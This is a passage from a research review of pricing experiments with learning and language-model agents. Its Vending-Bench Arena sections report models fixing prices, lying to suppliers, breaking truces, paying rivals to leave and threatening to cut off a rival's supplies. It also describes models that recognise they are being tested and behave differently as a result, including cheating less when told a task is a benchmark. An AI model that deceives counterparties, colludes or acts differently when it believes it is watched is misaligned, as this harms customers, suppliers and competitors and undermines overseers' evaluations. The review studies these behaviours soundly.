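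The researchers measured welfare as consumer surplus (what customers would have been willing to pay, minus what they paid) plus profits over all four periods. When a firm exited, welfare was sometimes higher than in the benchmark. Consumers gained most when firm 0's advantage was only just large enough to force a rival out, because this took the deepest price cuts. With a larger advantage, firm 0 forced a rival out more easily and began to charge high prices sooner. Welfare could also rise because the firm that left was inefficient.

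We should not read much into the welfare result. The market closes after the fourth period, so customers benefit from the whole price war but pay the higher prices only briefly. If the survivors could keep charging those prices for years, customers could easily end up worse off overall.

### What the market left out

The short horizon also puts the predator at a disadvantage, because it has only a period or two to recover the profit it gave up. Predation was still profitable in four periods, which suggests that it would be profitable in a longer market too, as long as no firm that had left came back. The researchers did not test this, partly because the number of paths that their equilibrium check must search grows exponentially with the number of periods.

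Other features made predation easier. A firm whose demand fell below its cost had to leave the market, so it could not borrow money, cut its costs or close temporarily like McGee's refiners. No new firm could replace it. In theory, predation can still work when new firms can enter, provided they expect every entrant to be attacked, but it is an open question whether learning agents would form that expectation.

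The firms could not set prices below their own cost, which matters for the legal tests. This also limited how much profit a firm could sacrifice through aggressive pricing, because its profit could not fall below zero. Every firm that exited had higher costs than at least one of the others, so the experiment does not show that a learning agent could drive out an equally efficient rival.

### Finding a strategy that loses money first

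The ink shop's agent has a harder problem than firm 0, because it has to charge €8 for six months in a row by accident before it can learn that doing so is profitable. If half of its early prices are that low, the chance of low prices in any given six months is one in 64. If it later tries €8 in only one month out of ten, the chance is one in a million. An agent that changed its price daily would have to pick a low price on almost all of about 180 days. More frequent pricing therefore makes the strategy harder to find, unless each random trial lasts for weeks.

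Each failed attempt also makes the agent less likely to try €8 again.

Firm 0 avoided most of these difficulties. It needed only about two low prices in a row. Even if no competitor left the market, a low price brought more customers in the next period, so learning could move towards predation in small steps. Firm 0 also had 20 million games to practise in. A real retailer could not get that much practice against actual competitors, so it would have to train its agent in a simulation, and what the agent learned would depend on the assumptions built into the simulation about how competitors fail.

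### Language models that never started the price war

A language model starts reinforcement learning with tendencies from the text it was trained on, which might make a price war easier or harder to discover. The nearest evidence comes from *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), which trained small language models in a two-firm pricing game. Neither firm could leave the market, so a price war could discipline a rival but not remove it.

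With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The model's opponent was a simple program that charged the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cut it by 10 to 25 per cent about half the time. Tran and Yu call this cheating. If the model responded to a cut with a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the opponent's reduced price, the opponent stopped cheating for ten periods. Tran and Yu call this response a price war. The model's price was still above cost, but it gave up about 27 per cent of a period's competitive profit. Over a session of 16 periods, responding this way was the most profitable strategy, earning 15 per cent more than ignoring the cuts and 5 per cent more than the best alternatives, one of which was to match the cuts.

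The main model was Qwen3-0.6B, which is tiny by current standards at 600 million parameters. Tran and Yu trained it nine times, and it never learned the price war but learned to match the cuts instead.

The model had an incentive to start price wars but rarely did. Tran and Yu calculated that one price war early in a session would have earned more than matching a price cut, by about one period's competitive profit, and the training method gave each price credit for later profits. Yet each training run produced only 5 to 23 price wars in roughly 40,000 responses to a price cut. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), plays eight versions of the same session and reinforces responses that did better than the group's average. If all eight versions match the cut, the group contains no price war to compare with matching.

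Larger models were no more likely to start a price war. Before any training, four Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters did so twice in 31,543 answers. They mostly priced far above their opponent. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports a similar tendency in off-the-shelf models facing programs that undercut them. Those models set high prices for the programs to follow, which kept market prices above cost.

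Tran and Yu got the same result when they used PPO, which can learn even when all the sessions turn out alike, and when they tried two other opponents against which a price war would have earned 9 to 19 per cent more than any alternative. They also pushed the model harder towards random answers in a version with a cheaper price war. The model tried the war more often but did not adopt it, and its answers eventually became unreadable.

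Q-learning, which starts with no learned behavior, did much better than the language models. In 49 of 50 runs, it learned to answer a substantial share of the cuts with a price war. But it needed three million periods, about 30 times as many as the language models had. With close to the same number of periods as they had, it used the price war in only one run in 50. When Tran and Yu used the list of prices from Calvano and colleagues' experiments, which has none low enough for a price war against this opponent, the programs could only match the cuts. A firm that sets a minimum price for its software may therefore rule out a predatory strategy unintentionally.

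It is less clear that price cuts by Q-learning programs deter undercutting when both firms are learning programs. The first experiments found that undercutting for a single period was unprofitable because the other program retaliated. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, confirmed this in 92 per cent of pairs. But they also calculated that the best possible deviation from the high prices raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average, so a rival that knew the program well could profit by undercutting it.

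### Price wars inserted by hand

If the model failed to learn the price war only because it rarely tried it, adding price wars to the training data should help it learn. Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's responses to a price cut with a price war and updated the model as if it had chosen the price war itself. For the first 70 to 90 rounds of training, the model's own behaviour hardly changed. By the end, 30 to 58 per cent of its own responses were price wars. The opponent cheated about 2.4 times per session, down from 6.8, and the model earned 1.40 times the competitive profit, up from 1.30.

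In the table, a run counts as having learned the price war if at least a tenth of its responses to price cuts were price wars.

| Training against the cheating opponent | Runs | Learned the price war |
|---|---|---|
| Language models without help, all versions | 27 | 0 |
| Price war inserted in 1 of 10 answers | 4 | 4 |
| Price war inserted in 3 of 100 answers | 2 | 2 |
| Random prices inserted instead | 3 | 2 |
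| Price wars fought but left out of the update | 1 | 0 |
| Same low price inserted when the opponent had not cheated | 1 | 0 |
| Q-learning with three million periods | 50 | 49 |

All the language models with inserted prices in this table are versions of Qwen3-0.6B trained with GRPO. The last two of those rows show that the model had to get credit for the price war and that the war had to be a response to a price cut. The model also had to value future profit, since one rewarded only for the current period's profit learned nothing from the inserted wars. Inserting random prices also worked, though learning took longer. The model only had to try many prices in the right situation, so nobody had to know in advance that a price war was the answer.

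Models that had learned to start a price war did not always do so in other situations. Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself and forced one copy to cut its price. Of the four models in the second row of the table, two started a price war only when the cut was from the monopoly price, as it always had been in training. The third did so only early in a session, and the fourth did so in every situation they tested. In one of the runs with fewer inserted wars, the two copies undercut each other until they were selling at or below cost in all 40 sessions, and the price reached zero in 38 of them. Neither copy could leave the market, so neither ever benefited from the price war.

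A company could unintentionally do something similar to inserting price wars by hand. If it trained an agent on its own pricing records, and its managers had once fought off a competitor with low prices, the records would contain the strategy, which the agent would probably not have found alone. Whether the agent adopted it would depend on how much the training credited the low prices for the later profits.

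These results may not hold for the strongest models. Tran and Yu trained models with at most 4 billion parameters, and a price that was almost low enough earned no reward against their opponent, so the strategy was unusually hard to learn in steps. A more capable model might generate the idea of a price war without ever having tried one. Tran and Yu also tested GPT-5.2 without further training, and 46 per cent of its responses mentioned price wars or retaliation. But when a rival cut its price by 10 per cent, GPT-5.2 only matched the cut.

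The same experiments suggest that learning agents could be susceptible to discipline by rivals. Against an opponent that copied its last price, Qwen3-0.6B learned to keep its own price at the monopoly level, because every cut cost it money one period later. It never learned to punish other firms itself. A dominant firm that consistently answered price cuts could perhaps train a competitor's software not to compete on price.

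### Other experiments in which firms can fail

Few learning experiments let firms enter or leave a market, and even fewer measure whether one firm gains from another's exit. Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, come close. They simulated an economy with 100 firms selling consumer goods. Most of the firms followed a fixed rule that moved their prices towards the market average, while a few used Q-learning to maximise profit.

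When each consumer compared only two firms, a single Q-learning firm charged very high prices and sold little. When each compared five, the learning firm priced just below its competitors and sold as much as it could. Brusatin and colleagues call this strategy dumping, and found that it made the rule-based firms more likely to go bankrupt. But it looks more like ordinary competition against slow rivals than predation, because the low price was profitable immediately and the firm had no losses to recover later. The firm also observed only its unsold stock and how its price compared with the average, so it could not have targeted a competitor in financial trouble. With 100 firms in the market, it would have gained little from one bankruptcy anyway.

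The reward can also teach an agent to keep its competitors in business. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model in a market where bankrupt firms never return and where untrained models had often undercut each other into bankruptcy. During training, the share of firms that survived rose from 21 to 87 per cent, and the price settled near $2 for a product that cost $1. However, the researchers rewarded the model for stable markets as well as profit and instructed it never to sell below cost, so an agent trained on profit alone might have learned a different strategy.

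An agent that can do more than set prices may not need a price war. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Brett Hollenbeck used reinforcement learning to solve a model where firms can enter, leave, invest and merge. His main finding was that mergers harm consumers in the short run but give firms a strong incentive to enter and invest. Researchers could use such a model to test McGee's argument that it is better to buy a rival than to fight it, by giving the firms both options.

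No learning experiment seems to have studied limit pricing specifically, in which a firm sets a low price to persuade a newcomer to stay away. The evidence for it comes from companies run by people. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) discusses airlines that lowered their fares when Southwest Airlines became more likely to enter a route, before it had entered. An agent could learn this only if its training included potential competitors that watch its prices before deciding whether to enter.

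## Experiments in which language models ran competing businesses

The learning programs in the last section could do little except choose prices, but a language-model agent that runs a whole business can also trade and make agreements with its competitors. Much of the evidence on these agents comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs in which several models each run a vending machine at the same location for a year. The models have often fixed prices and lied to suppliers. They have tried to exclude rivals less often, and when they did, they mostly used control over supplies or paid rivals to leave the market rather than selling at a loss.

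### How the Arena works

The Arena adds competition to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a single-player test in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders stock by email, moves the goods from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and even trusted ones can go out of business. The simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance.

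In the Arena, the agents can also email, pay and trade with each other, and report each other for unfair behaviour. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, they know that their competitors are AI systems but not which models they are, because the agents use human pseudonyms. Customers almost always buy from the cheapest machine.

Anthropic quotes the Arena's instructions in the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, an April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks. Each agent is told to outperform the other agents and "maximize your profits relative to theirs". It is also told that after a year "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" and the rest face shutdown.

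A firm that seeks relative profit can gain from an exclusionary price cut without later recouping its losses. Suppose the larger ink shop cared only about how far its profit exceeded the smaller shop's, and offered the 100 contested customers a price of €8. If the smaller shop kept its price at €14, it would lose those customers and the €400 a month it earns from them. The larger shop would lose €200 by serving them, so its lead would grow by €200. If the smaller shop matched the price and kept its customers, its profit of €400 would become a loss of €200, and the larger shop's lead would grow by €600. In both cases the lead would grow in the first month, even if the smaller shop never closed.

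However, the Arena's other rules make it hard to bankrupt a competitor through low prices. In the single-player test, an agent is eliminated only after failing to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. If the same rule applies in the Arena, an agent that stopped trading with its $500 intact could pay the fee for 250 days and survive until day 261. Like McGee's oil refiners, it could close cheaply and wait for the price war to end. A competitor's supplies are an easier target, because every agent has to keep buying stock and some wholesalers are unreliable.

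### Early 2026: paying rivals to leave and threatening their supplies

In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. The Blockworks newsletter *The theory and practice of AI companies* adds that the model deceived competitors about suppliers. When a competitor called Owen was short of stock, Opus 4.6 took the opportunity to profit by selling Owen KitKats for $1.75 each, a 75 per cent markup.

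Blockworks reports that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, paid competitors to leave markets and raised its prices once it had those markets to itself. McGee thought a sensible monopolist would do something close to this instead of fighting a price war, and the Arena had nothing like merger control to prevent it. But Blockworks does not say how much Sonnet 4.6 paid, how far its prices rose or how often it did this. All the machines in the Arena share a location, so the "markets" may have been single products, such as soft drinks. Sonnet 4.6 also undercut a competitor to make it accept a proposal to cooperate, which is closer to collusion than to exclusion because the competitor was supposed to stay in the market.

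The clearest attempt to control a rival came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which competed against Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, it turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies in order to dictate the competitor's prices. A seller can't ignore such a threat if it has stopped dealing with other wholesalers, because its vending machine may be empty before a new order arrives.

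Andon Labs considered this version of Mythos Preview substantially more aggressive than the two older models, neither of which behaved this way in those games. Anthropic says it could not provide the final version for testing, but it expected that version to behave at least modestly better because it had done so in other internal tests, though few of those tests involved both several agents and long tasks.

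### May to July 2026: cartels, a price-war threat and discounts with conditions

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found none of the deception or supply threats in Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had seen in other recent Claude models. The model still took part in agreements to fix prices and divide the market. After accepting one of them, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent.

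It also frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they did not keep to the agreed prices. In one email, it said that it and an ally had much deeper reserves, and that the third seller "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". This is the theory of predation against rivals who run out of money. But the threat was meant to make the third seller raise its prices again, so all three would have stayed in business if it had worked.

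*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, June 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and dictate its prices. In its reasoning trace, the model wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordination.

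In July, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 went into wholesaling without being instructed to and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Such an offer mainly coordinates prices, but it could also raise a rival's costs, because a competitor that refuses may have to pay more for the same goods than one that accepts.

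The three models kept making agreements and breaking them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices after learning they would compete on a busy street. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes one deal. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Since Arena customers nearly always choose the cheapest machine, GPT-5.6 Sol could win most of the sales while giving up only one cent of its 65-cent margin.

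Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but it later made similar proposals. After breaking one agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 said nothing for a week while it and GPT-5.6 Sol undercut Kimi K3. Kimi K3 finished the round with about $3,200, GPT-5.6 Sol with $7,400 and Opus 5 with $7,000. Customers benefited from the low prices, but Opus 5's silence may have delayed Kimi K3's response.

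### Results since July 2026

In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described four Arena games between those three models, and none of the models colluded. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Andon Labs' summary of the models' misconduct mentions no attempt to control a rival's supplies or pay a rival to leave.

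All three models lied to suppliers, however. In a single-player run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it would hide duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number. This distinction matters because models often misremember prices.

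Fable 5.2, the newest Claude model in the test, ran the single-player version in November. It came only twelfth, possibly because it suspected throughout the year that it was being tested.

### Which of these acts were exclusion?

The table sorts the acts by their main effect. Some could belong in more than one group.

| What the model did | Model | Main category | Reason or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
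| Paid competitors to leave, then raised prices | Sonnet 4.6 | Exclusion | The rivals left for money, not because of a better offer |
| Made a rival depend on its supplies, then threatened to cut them off | Early Mythos Preview | Exclusion | A threat of foreclosure, used to control the rival's prices |
| Planned to make a rival depend on its supplies | Fable 5 | Exclusion | A plan, which may not have succeeded |
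| Offered discounts to rivals that followed its retail prices | Opus 5 | Collusion | Could also raise costs for a rival that refused |
| Fixed prices or divided the market | Opus 4.8 | Collusion | The rivals were meant to stay |
| Threatened a price war against a seller that undercut the agreed price | Opus 4.8 | Collusion | Could become predatory if the model carried out the threat |
| Undercut a rival to make it cooperate | Sonnet 4.6 | Collusion | Discipline, not removal |
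| Deceived competitors about suppliers | Opus 4.6 | Deception | Could also raise rivals' costs |
| Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it by a cent | GPT-5.6 Sol | Deception | The lower price itself was competition |
| Hid a broken truce for a week | Opus 5 | Deception | May have delayed the rival's response |
| Invented competing offers when bargaining with suppliers | Opus 5, Opus 5.5 | Deception | Harmed suppliers more than rivals |
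| Sold KitKats at a 75% markup to a rival short of stock | Opus 4.6 | Hard competition | The rival could refuse |

The KitKat sale and the Mythos Preview threat show that the same kind of trade can fall into different categories. Even at a high price, the KitKat sale probably left Owen better off than an empty machine would have. The sale would start to look like exclusion if Opus 4.6 had first persuaded Owen to give up other suppliers, or had made further deliveries depend on what Owen charged.

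None of the exclusionary acts in the table is a price war that drove a competitor out. This fits the theory that strategies with an immediate benefit are easier to find than those that lose money first. The Arena's rules could also explain it, because they let a competitor survive for a long time without selling anything. These models might therefore use predatory pricing in a market where businesses go bankrupt quickly.

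The agents also did not need the millions of practice rounds that firm 0 had. They probably worked out their strategies by reasoning or copied them from accounts of how people run businesses, though earlier training on similar tasks may have helped.

### Did misconduct help the models win?

The rankings provide little evidence that misconduct improved results. Fable 5, the only model to propose cartels in its five games, finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In May, GPT-5.5 had also beaten Opus 4.8, which took part in cartels. Andon Labs cites GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as models that scored well without misconduct. GPT-6 Astra had the highest single-player score in September, averaging $15,515.

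GPT-6 Sol, by contrast, won three of its four Arena games and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with about $8,000 for each of its opponents. It lied to suppliers, but so did its opponents, so lying alone cannot explain its lead.

The final balances mostly reflect how well a model runs a business. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept charging far more for Coke than its competitors after sales had stopped. A model that makes these mistakes could lose even if its cartels were profitable. To find out whether a tactic such as the supply threat is profitable, researchers could restart a game from just before the threat, run it several times with and without the threat, and compare the balances.

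### Few games and selected examples

Andon Labs' Arena results come from only five games for Fable 5, six for Opus 5 and four for the September models. Even the single-player averages are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports headline scores averaged over five runs, and Opus 5's average of $11,182 has a margin of plus or minus $2,094. The gap of about $400 between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 in July is therefore weak evidence of which is the better competitor.

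In other business simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would still appear by chance about one time in ten.

The evidence for exclusion is even weaker. It consists of striking episodes that the tester, Andon Labs, chose to describe. These show that a model can threaten to withhold supplies, but not how often it would do so. Andon Labs also cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

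### Instructions that reward relative profit

A real firm would more likely tell its agent to earn as much as possible than to earn more than its competitors. The threat of a shutdown may also have made the models act more ruthlessly. The Arena could therefore overstate how often an agent with an ordinary goal would try to exclude a rival.

But the instructions cannot explain all of the agents' behavior. The lies to suppliers that Andon Labs quotes from Opus 5.5 came from single-player runs, where the agent had no competitors. A goal of relative profit should also make collusion less attractive, because two sellers who agree on higher prices cannot both increase their lead over each other. With three sellers, two can gain at the expense of the third, as Opus 4.8 and its ally may have been trying to do. Even so, the frequent cartels suggest that the models often pursued absolute profit instead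 of the goal in the prompt. Running the same games with a goal of absolute profit would show how much the prompt's wording affects the agents' behavior.

### Models that suspect a simulation

The models often recognized or guessed that the Arena was not real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation. If a model behaves badly only because it believes nobody can get hurt, the Arena overstates how dangerous it is. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, replies that nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from the real world as reliably as people tell a video game from real life.

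A model can also behave better than usual when it suspects it is being tested. When Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, it seemed to be avoiding a penalty built into the simulation more than acting on ethical objections. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had turned down collusion on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term profit. Sonnet 4.5's restraint seems more likely to carry over to an unmonitored market.

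Fable 5.2 was an extreme case of a model treating the simulation as a test. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it recalled the benchmark's paper, including how the simulation calculates demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Because it treated the simulation as a test, even perfect behaviour towards its competitors would have been weak evidence of how it would treat real ones.

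Another test of the same model measured the effect of such suspicion. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task designed to elicit cheating. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative and does not concern markets, but it suggests that tests of the newest models may understate misconduct more than tests of older ones did.

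Anthropic's own audits also found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5 (cheema 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The audits don't establish whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

Such audits can also miss behaviour that competition brings out. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported when it released Opus 5 that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Days later, Arena results appeared in which Opus 5 broke 11 truces. Both results could be correct, because a model may be honest with its users but much less honest with competitors.

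### From simulated to real businesses

Blockworks reports that Andon Labs has also let models run real businesses, including vending machines in two offices and a shop in San Francisco. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer Andon Labs test from late 2026, models choose their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales.

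These agents had no market power to abuse and only 77 hours to build a business, so we cannot infer from the results how an agent would behave if it took over pricing and purchasing at a company that already dominated its market. But the results are a reason to doubt that success with a simulated vending machine carries over to an ordinary market.

### Selling below cost without a plan

Low prices can bankrupt competitors even if no agent is trying to exclude anyone. *Agent Bazaar*, the simulation in which Karten and colleagues trained a small language model to keep markets stable, showed this in an initial experiment with models that lacked that training. Five firms run by the same model sold an identical product for 365 days. Each started with $500, paid $1 for each unit and $2 a day in overheads, and left permanently if its cash fell below zero. An average of 30 customers a day each compared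 three randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest.

With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the firms undercut each other until they were selling below $1, and 87 per cent went bankrupt. The surviving firm then charged about $3.42. With GPT-5.4, 67 per cent failed and prices ended at about $3.69. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firm failed and the price settled at about $1.94. But Sonnet 4.6 reportedly paid competitors to leave markets in the Arena, so a model that avoids one exclusionary strategy may still use another.

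The firms in the Gemini markets probably did not plan to drive out their rivals, even though the sequence of losses, exits and then a high price looks just like predation. Each firm could see only its own last three days of results, which makes a long campaign hard to carry out. The bankruptcy rate also corresponds to 13 of the 15 firms in three runs. Since only two firms survived, at least one of the three markets must have ended with no sellers, which no predator would choose.

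The simulation also made it difficult to save money for a price war, because firms paid a daily tax of 5 per cent on their cash. A firm with a steady daily profit could therefore never build up more than about 20 days' profit. A firm that started with $500 and neither bought nor sold anything would be bankrupt by day 51.

This tax may help to explain why many firms went bankrupt even when they were told never to sell below cost. Karten and colleagues gave some firms this instruction and also told them not to follow competitors' price cuts. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65 per cent still went bankrupt, even if all five had these instructions. In such a market, the cheapest firm can win every customer, and the others may run out of cash within two months without ever selling at a loss. A competition authority that looked only for below-cost prices would miss these bankruptcies,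 though it might have no reason to object to them.

### How training changed the outcome

Training made the small model better at keeping its price above cost and helped the other firms survive. The survival rate among competitors without the special instructions rose from zero before training to 68 per cent afterwards. Karten and colleagues argue that the trained firms created a price floor that stopped the undercutting.

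This stability meant higher prices for customers. If five firms share 30 customers equally, each sells six units a day, and overheads add about 33 cents to the $1 unit cost. The price of about $2 after training was therefore around 50 per cent above average cost, not counting the tax. Training of this kind can protect competitors from accidental exclusion, but it may also weaken price competition.

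It may not protect them from a deliberate predator, however. The trained model competed against fixed copies of the untrained model, which could not adapt to it. An opponent that kept learning might discover that it could easily undercut a firm that never follows a price cut. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test markets in which the other agents keep adapting.

### Fake sellers that crowd out honest ones

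*Agent Bazaar* also includes a used-car market in which one agent controls several seller accounts and advertises poor cars as good ones, using a different writing style for each account. When buyers' reviews lower an account's reputation below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent closes it and opens a new one with a reputation of 0.8. The researchers assigned this behaviour, so the experiment shows what such a scheme can achieve but not whether a model would choose it.

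Fake accounts could exclude honest sellers by crowding them out of the listings that buyers see. In this market, a buyer sees up to five listings at a time. If nine of the 12 sellers are fake accounts run by one dishonest agent, an average of nearly four out of five listings shown belong to that agent.

The honest sellers did surprisingly well. With three fake accounts, the dishonest agent took less than 5 per cent of revenue. With nine, it took between 10 and 17 per cent, depending on the model the buyers used, and the three honest sellers kept the rest. However, buyers made only about six purchases per round instead of ten, possibly because they had lost trust or because fewer honest sellers were left.

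When half of the sellers were fake, instructing buyers to check prices, descriptions and reputations against each other reduced the fake sellers' share of revenue by about 30 per cent. A small model recognised 88 per cent of the fake sellers before further training and 92 per cent after it. Reputation scores made fake sellers easier to recognise, because their scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 while honest sellers' scores stayed nearly perfect.

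## Sabotage of rivals by means other than price

The fake sellers in *Agent Bazaar* crowded out honest ones because researchers had assigned them that behaviour. There is much less evidence that agents harm competitors directly without such an assignment. Auction theory shows when harming a competitor would be profitable, and agents in a simple game learned to remove each other from play. In the closest case outside a game, copies of one model accidentally shut each other down while working on maths problems.

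### Making a rival pay more at auction

Online shops buy much of their advertising through auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so a bidder that seeks only to maximize its own profit does best to bid what the item is worth to it.

Suppose the two ink shops are bidding for an advertising slot worth €10 to the smaller shop and €6 to the larger one. If they bid those amounts, the smaller shop wins, pays €6 and gains €4. If the larger shop bids €9 instead, the smaller shop still wins but pays €9 and gains only €1, while the larger shop spends nothing. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) points out that a losing bidder in such an auction can increase the winner's payment by bidding just under the winning bid.

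Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2007), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, studied bidders that have a reason to do this. With two bidders, a spiteful bidder in their sense maximises

(1 − α) × own profit − α × rival's profit

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the rival's losses. Despite the name, such a bidder need not feel any ill will. Brandt and colleagues give the example of a closed market, where a competitor's loss is likely to bring future gains. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (2010) also traces some spite to the long-term benefits of making competitors worse off. If every euro the smaller shop loses will later earn the larger shop *k* euros, a larger shop that cares only about profit should bid as if α were k / (1 + k).

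The larger shop usually has to guess how high it can safely bid. If it bids €9 and the slot is worth only €8 to the smaller shop, the larger shop wins and pays €8 for something worth €6 to it. Suppose it knows only that the smaller shop's value is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €10, and that the smaller shop bids its true value. The larger shop, with a value of *v*, should then raise its bid *b* until the extra risk of overpaying balances the extra harm:

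(1 − α) × (b − v) = α × (10 − b)

which gives

b = v + α × (10 − v)

The table shows the results for a value of €6. The two middle columns compare each bid with an honest bid of €6.

| Larger shop's bid | Its average loss per auction | Smaller shop's average loss | Value of *k* that makes this the best bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| €6 | €0 | €0 | 0 |
| €7 | €0.05 | €0.35 | 1/3 |
| €8 | €0.20 | €0.60 | 1 |
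| €9 | €0.45 | €0.75 | 3 |

Overbidding by €1 hurts the smaller shop seven times as much as the larger one, so even a modest future gain would justify it. An agent rewarded for relative profit, as in Vending-Bench Arena, would have reason to bid €8 even without any future gain, because a euro lost by its only rival is worth as much to it as a euro earned.

The seller of the slot may benefit too. Brandt and colleagues found that when all bidders are even slightly spiteful, a second-price auction brings in more money on average than a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid. The exception is when bidders are so spiteful that they do not care about their own profit. An advertising platform may therefore have little financial reason to discourage spiteful bids. In a first-price auction, a losing bid cannot raise what the winner pays in that round, although it may lead the winner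 to bid more next time.

### Exhausting an advertising budget

High bids do more damage when the rival has a fixed budget. Suppose 100 slots come up each month and the smaller shop has €600 to spend, enough to buy all of them at €6 each. If the larger shop always bids €9, the smaller shop runs out of money after 66 slots, around the 20th of the month. The larger shop can then buy the other 34 at the auction's minimum price. If the minimum is €1, the larger shop gains €5 on each slot, or €170 a month, up from nothing.

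The larger shop profits within the month, so it has a reason to use this tactic even if it places no value on its rival's losses. The tactic should also be easier to learn by trial and error than predatory pricing, because an agent that tries bidding €9 loses nothing as long as the smaller shop keeps outbidding it.

However, the smaller shop can protect itself by spreading its spending over the month. A common method is pacing, in which a bidder sets each bid by multiplying the slot's value to it by a number that it lowers after overspending and raises after underspending. If the smaller shop paces its bids, it starts to bid less when the price jumps to €9. Once its bids fall to €8.90, the larger shop wins and pays €8.90 for slots worth €6 to it. The smaller shop still gets fewer slots than before, but the attack now costs the larger shop money.

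Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, proved that a version of this method is hard to exploit. They considered a learning bidder that paces its bids and a strategic opponent, each with a budget. Their benchmark is the most the opponent could gain from a long-run plan if the learner adapted fully to each phase of it. With one budget, the best plan may have two phases, such as heavy spending followed by light spending. The opponent can beat this benchmark by changing tactics faster than the learner can adapt, but by at most an amount proportional to T^(2/3), where T is the number of auctions. A thousand times as many auctions raises this limit only a hundredfold, so the possible extra gain per auction shrinks towards zero.

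This guarantee covers an opponent that tries to win as much value as possible for itself. It does not limit the harm from an opponent willing to give up some of that value to hurt the learner. The proof also assumes that if the learner values a slot at all, it values the slot at more than a tiny fraction of what the opponent does.

These are mathematical results about what a spiteful or strategic bidder should do, so they don't show that an agent trained to maximize profit would discover the same tactics.

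### A game in which agents learned to remove each other

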